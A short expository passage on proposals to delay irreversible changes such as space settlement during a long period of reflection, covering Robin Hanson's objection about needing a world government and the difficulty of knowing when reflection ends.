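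The economist Robin Hanson objects that preventing irreversible changes for so long would require a powerful world government, which might never allow the period to end. Settling space is the hardest case, because a single group that left early could claim resources while everyone else was still discussing what to do with them. Enforcing a treaty that restricted long-distance launches would take much less power than policing all research, but somebody would still have to do it for centuries.

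It is also hard to tell when reflection is complete. A safety pause can end when a test shows that a machine works, but people have disagreed about the good life for thousands of years and may never stop. Looking for futures that people with very different values could all accept, perhaps by dividing the resources of space among them, would be more workable than waiting for agreement. Communities could then begin with the steps that are easiest to reverse and put off the others for longer.
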